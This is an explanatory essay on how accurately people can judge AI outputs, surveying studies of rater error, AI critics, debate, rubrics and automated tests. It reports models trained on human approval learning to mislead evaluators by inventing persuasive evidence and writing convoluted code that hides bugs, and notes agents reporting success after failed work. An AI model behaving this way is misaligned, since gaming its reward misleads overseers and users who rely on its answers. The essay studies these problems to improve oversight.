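Sophie's teachers didn't need to know all of the roughly 10,000 possible situations in her kitchen, because they could see on the screen whether there was a cake. A person rating a language model may be unable to tell whether even one answer is right. A long argument may rest on a source that doesn't exist, a program may fail only on inputs that nobody tries, and an AI agent may report success after hours of work that went wrong near the start.

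### Success that anyone can see

Sophie's failures were as obvious as her successes. If she put the eggs in the oven, the program gave her a reward of −1 and sent her back to the start. At the end of the session, Thomaz and colleagues could score each teacher by how much of the cake Sophie baked on her own.

Most of the other robot studies used tasks like this. Ho's participants could see the path to the house, and MacGlashan's could see which tiles the dog had to avoid. Researchers need such tasks because a habit like rising standards is hard to recognise unless the researcher and the teacher agree on what counts as good behaviour.

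A person giving feedback first forms an opinion of the behaviour, then turns that opinion into a signal, such as a key press or a choice. The robot studies are informative about the second step, but much less so about what people do when the first step fails.

Suppose one of two programs is correct and the other has a hidden bug, which a rater notices 30% of the time. If the rater otherwise guesses, the correct program wins 65% of comparisons. But if the faulty program looks neater, and the rater picks the neater one whenever no bug is apparent, the correct program wins only 30%. Asking raters to compare answers doesn't remove this error, just as it doesn't remove a preference for flattery. Adding raters makes the error more likely, since the majority of three independent raters would pick the correct program only 22% of the time.

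### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on judgments like these. The models were small and are now old, but the researchers knew the right answer to every question, so they could measure the raters' mistakes directly.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of its roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) would take about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on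 their own tests. The researchers judged correctness using an average of 34 tests per problem.

Evaluators had a reason to be careful because correct judgments paid more. In the reading task, a correct judgment earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. In the programming task, a confident judgment earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. In each task, evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

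The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
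|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lower effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

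After training, the reading model made up more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

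Raters can end up approving more wrong answers even if they stay just as careful, because training moves the model towards the kind of wrong answer they are more likely to approve. Suppose they approve 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of polished ones, and the reward model scores each kind by its approval rate. Before training, 80% of the model's answers to questions it can't solve are clumsy and 20% are polished, so raters approve 30% of them. In the idealised formula for training, with a KL penalty weight of 0.2, the odds of a polished answer rise by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12. Three-quarters of the wrong answers are then polished, and raters approve 58% of all wrong answers.

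The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because no person supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward was a reasonable substitute for evaluators' judgments, since it correlated with them at 0.59, while the judgments correlated with each other at 0.63. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward and not from reinforcement learning.

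The size of the effect may be quite different for current models and for raters with more time. A rater with 15 minutes could have read the whole passage and caught some of the invented quotations.

### How accurate raters are now

Even checking a single sentence is hard. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people use web searches to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and majority votes matched them 80.6% of the time. The reference labels also came from people, though more careful ones, so some mismatches may come from errors in the labels.

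When the researchers repeated the exercise with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, individual accuracy rose substantially, to 82.7%. But errors accumulate over a long answer. If errors are independent, a rater this accurate would judge every sentence in a ten-sentence paragraph correctly only 15% of the time.

The record of an AI agent's work can be far longer. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, failed attempts averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. That is roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read.

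People who read records of an agent's steps often disagree about which step caused it to fail. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science tried to find that step. When two of them examined the same record, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. If each failure has a single cause, at most one of two people who disagree can be right, so their average accuracy was at most about 70%. It could have been much lower, because two people can agree on the wrong step.

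Raters also have difficulty with smaller questions about each step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators inspected each of 1,373 steps for errors. Their agreement was 0.538, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Both groups knew that the agent had failed, which a rater looking at an ordinary attempt would not know.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information a rater needs. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read what AI systems had written and judged whether the systems had followed instructions about how to do a task. The majority failed to recognise any of the 15 cases of genuine compliance. The study was small and deliberately difficult, but it illustrates why a rater may need a log of what the system did as well as the system's own account.

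Few recent studies measure how accurately people judge code. *Between the Commits* (2026), which examines a codebase written entirely by AI, compares human and AI verdicts on what a coding assistant said. The two agreed on 98.2% of checkable facts and 93.3% of proposed design fixes. The lower agreement on design fixes fits the idea that designs are harder to judge, but the human and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

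### Help from another model

A developer can give raters an AI assistant that looks for mistakes. OpenAI's early version, CriticGPT, wrote critiques of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

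People working with an AI don't always do better than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that a language model's direct answers were right on exactly three of the four. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

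Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, which used long answers, people became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

The type of help matters too. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was 87.7% accurate overall, well above the accuracy of their human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority votes were about 11 percentage points more accurate. Having people check those sentences and the AI check the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

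The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. When people saw only its search results and quotations, their individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and didn't fall on those it had judged incorrectly. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the others.

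The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from raters who saw the quotations. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, since the assisted ratings came later and the raters could have taken part before. In the last round, with experienced raters, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and accuracy fell when raters saw the AI's full output and its confidence.

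Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned side did not help.

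The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. People started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). In the fact-checking study, a one-round debate didn't help raters.

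AI help can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. Its original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement, but a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality should test for this effect.

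Some projects use AI to decide what people look at. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) reviewed only agent records in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error. This saves a lot of reading, and annotators can reject false alarms, but they never see a record whose errors every judge missed. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), an AI drafted the labels and two people then reviewed each complete record. They might have trusted the draft too much, but they could find what it left out.

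AI reviewers can miss important concerns. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI reviews with 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers found only 5–7% of the concerns they could have checked against facts, and at most 2.2% of those in the category that required the most judgment. Where the outcome was recorded, the files' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed. The AI reviewers may also have raised valid concerns that people did not, which this comparison doesn't count.

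### Teaching raters a criterion

Developers can also try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this in a delivery game on a grid. A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to make them judge either by the points collected along the route (the partial-return model) or by the quality of the driver's decisions (the regret model).

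In the first experiment, people saw each route's points or regret on the screen but were not told to use the number. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it, then judged 50 pairs of routes. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

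| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards points collected | Shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 (points), 43 (decisions), 42 (control) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

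People trained on the delivery task and then judged routes in a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Only training in the simpler criterion, counting points, carried over to the new game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble focusing than the group that counted points. Untrained people also already judged largely by the quality of decisions, which left less room for training to change judgments.

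In another variant, with ten people per group, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. Asking about decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected. Instead, it significantly shifted their choices towards the quality of decisions (p < 0.05). The wording of a question can therefore change people's choices in a way the developer did not intend.

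Following the criterion more closely didn't always produce better training data. After people were trained in the original game, a learner that used the choices of those who counted points behaved comparatively poorly. In the new game, learners reached near-perfect behaviour more often with choices from either trained group than with the control group's, even though one trained group had shown no detectable shift.

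The p-values should be read cautiously because the tests compared individual judgments, and each person gave dozens. If ten people each judge 50 pairs, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 500 judgments provide only about as much information as 145 independent ones.

All of these tasks were grid worlds with a reward that the researchers had written and taught to the participants. The first intervention needed that reward to calculate the numbers on the screen, and nobody has such a formula for a good legal argument. Participants could also see each route in full, so the experiments show that people can learn to apply a criterion to behaviour they can see. A rater who doesn't notice a bug will not find it just because the question now asks which program is correct.

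### What tests, rubrics and experts can settle

AI companies can run automatic checks, write narrow rubrics and hire experts instead of relying on hurried people reading unfamiliar material. For some answers, this removes most of the difficulty of checking them.

Automatic checks can show whether calculations and well-tested code are correct, provided the tests are hard to pass by accident. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests produced programs that fooled people, while rewarding it for passing the full set of tests mostly avoided this.

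A check of only a program's text can be badly wrong. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) describes a scanner for insecure settings that flagged a rule blocking open network access, because the rule contained the address it was meant to block. The scanner also passed a setting that was insecure. The study's procedure therefore requires checking what the configuration does, followed by a human decision.

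An AI judge cannot replace an automatic check. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), one trained model mostly wrote programs that couldn't run, but its score from an AI judge fell by less than three points. The judge approved 60.6% of the answers that failed a basic syntax check, which takes almost no compute to run.

Even perfect tests cover only part of what people want from code. A program can pass every test and still be more complicated than the user asked for. *SWE-IF* (2025) compares 31 language models and finds that correctness and instruction-following together predict human preferences much better than either does alone.

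Rubrics help when success leaves visible evidence. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators used written rules to judge whether an agent had completed a computer task. They agreed in 89–99% of cases, and agreement was still high after allowing for chance. These annotators were graduate students, like those who agreed on the cause of a failure only 40.3% of the time, so expertise probably doesn't explain the difference. It is much easier to write a rule for whether an agent saved the right file than for which of its earlier decisions caused it to save the wrong one.

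Experts help most when other raters lack the knowledge to judge an answer. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose that most people would miss, but still needs hours to read a 49,000-word record. Experts may be more useful writing down the requirements for a correct answer than rating answers one at a time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small set of experiments in which AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short programs. The reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how much outside knowledge a bug required. In one case they missed that a program used the wrong method for estimating a rate between two known values, and raised a different concern instead. Someone who knew the right method could have written a test for it.

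The difficulty remains for long arguments, research plans, software designs and agents' work whose results nobody can test directly. A developer can split an argument into claims and have experts check each one, which should catch invented evidence. But some of the misleading arguments in the reading experiment contained subtle errors about cause and effect, and such an argument could reach a wrong conclusion even if every sentence in it were accurate.
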